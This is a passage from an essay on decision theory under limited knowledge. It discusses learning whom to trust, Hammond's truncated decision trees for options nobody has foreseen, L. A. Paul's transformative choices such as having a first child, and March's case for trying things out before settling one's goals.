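The average final belief is 50%, which is correct, but 60 of the 100 people end up below 50%. Ten of those 60 live in an honest town and will never find out, whereas nobody in a dishonest town goes on trusting strangers. Each person has drawn the correct conclusion from her evidence, so widespread pessimism about strangers doesn't show that people reason badly.

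Denrell and March found that learners give risky and new options more of a chance if they adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory. But such learners are slower to give up options that really are bad. An obligation to trust may have a similar effect. Dunning and colleagues think people trust strangers partly because they feel they should. If so, people who trust out of politeness collect evidence that a myopic maximiser with the same beliefs would never collect.

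### Options nobody has thought of

The agents discussed so far know what their options are, even if they don't know what they are worth. But Savage's cook may not have thought of breaking her egg into a saucer, and she can't assign a probability to a discovery she can't describe.

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2025) addresses this problem using decision trees, which are diagrams of an agent's possible choices and the events that may follow them. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" when it acquires branches that the agent had left out. He applies this idea to Ulysses, who is usually thought to be planning for a change in his desires. Hammond points out that Ulysses's options also change as the sorceress Circe advises him. Similarly, an investor saving for old age can't list all the goods she might want to buy, since some of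 them don't exist yet.

Other theorists handle such cases by assuming a single list of everything that could conceivably happen. Hammond objects that no agent could have such a list. He proposes that the agent draw the decision tree as far as she can, estimate how well things would go from each point where she stops, and maximise expected utility in this shortened tree. Chess programs do something similar when they analyse a number of moves ahead and evaluate the positions they reach. Hammond argues that the usual justification for maximising expected utility can be adapted to trees like these.

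Suppose a woman values a secure job at 60. The foreseeable results of a job at a new company are worth 50 to her on average, but she also expects it to lead to opportunities that she can't yet name. If she thinks these are worth another 15, she should take the new job, and if she thinks they are worth 5, she shouldn't. Under Hammond's method, she should include such an estimate instead of acting as if nothing new could happen. But her choice then depends on an estimate that the axioms hardly constrain. She can base it on experience of similar jobs, but the more novel the opportunity, the less relevant experience she will have.

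### Choices that change what one wants

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices where the agent lacks information about herself. Her main example is having a first child. She argues that people can't know beforehand what this will be like for them, and that it may also change what they care about most.

The woman could treat the first of these problems as ordinary uncertainty, asking parents how their lives have gone and using their answers to estimate probabilities and utilities. Paul replies that such evidence tells her how people respond in general, not how she would respond, and that relying on it alone would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life. A defender of expected utility can accept that the evidence is imperfect and still regard it as the best the woman has, since people use the same kind of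 evidence when deciding about operations they have never had.

The second problem, that becoming a parent would change her preferences, is harder. Suppose she now gives a life without children a utility of 70 and life as a parent 40, but if she became a parent she would give parenthood 90 and childlessness 30. Whichever she chooses, she will be glad of it afterwards. She can use expected utility theory to choose once she has a set of utilities, but not to decide whether to use her present utilities or the ones she would have as a parent. Averaging the two sets would require her to compare the strength of her present and future desires, which is as difficult as comparing the desires of two people. Ulysses could ignore the desires he would have near the sirens because he regarded them as a kind of madness, but she has no similar reason to ignore the ones she would have as a parent.

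Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become. This makes the choice a kind of exploration, but the earlier calculations don't support it, because a parent can't go back after trying it. Trying the partner once was worthwhile because the woman could stop if he turned out to be unreliable. If she had had to trust him for all n rounds, she could have expected only $4n, and she would have done better never to begin.

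James March, Denrell's co-author, had made a broader case for acting before knowing one's goals. In his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness", he objected to the usual advice to decide what you want first and then look for the best way to get it. People often develop their values by doing things, as children plainly do. March therefore recommended treating goals as hypotheses and sometimes being playful, by which he meant suspending the demand for consistent reasons to try out other purposes.

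Expected utility theory can accommodate part of this. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that he would love playing the cello. He can try it for a month and stop if he doesn't enjoy it. This is like the woman trying her partner, except that he learns about his own tastes. By the earlier formula, trying the cello could be worthwhile even if he expects to be disappointed.

But March also thought that activities can create the tastes by which people later judge them. If a month of practice would make the man love the cello, there is no existing taste for him to discover. A month of betting on horses might make him love that just as much, and either way he would later call the experiment a success. To prefer one experiment to the other beforehand, he needs some view about which desires are worth acquiring. March wanted people to return to consistent reasoning after a period of play, but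 by then the man will be judging the results partly by values he acquired through play.
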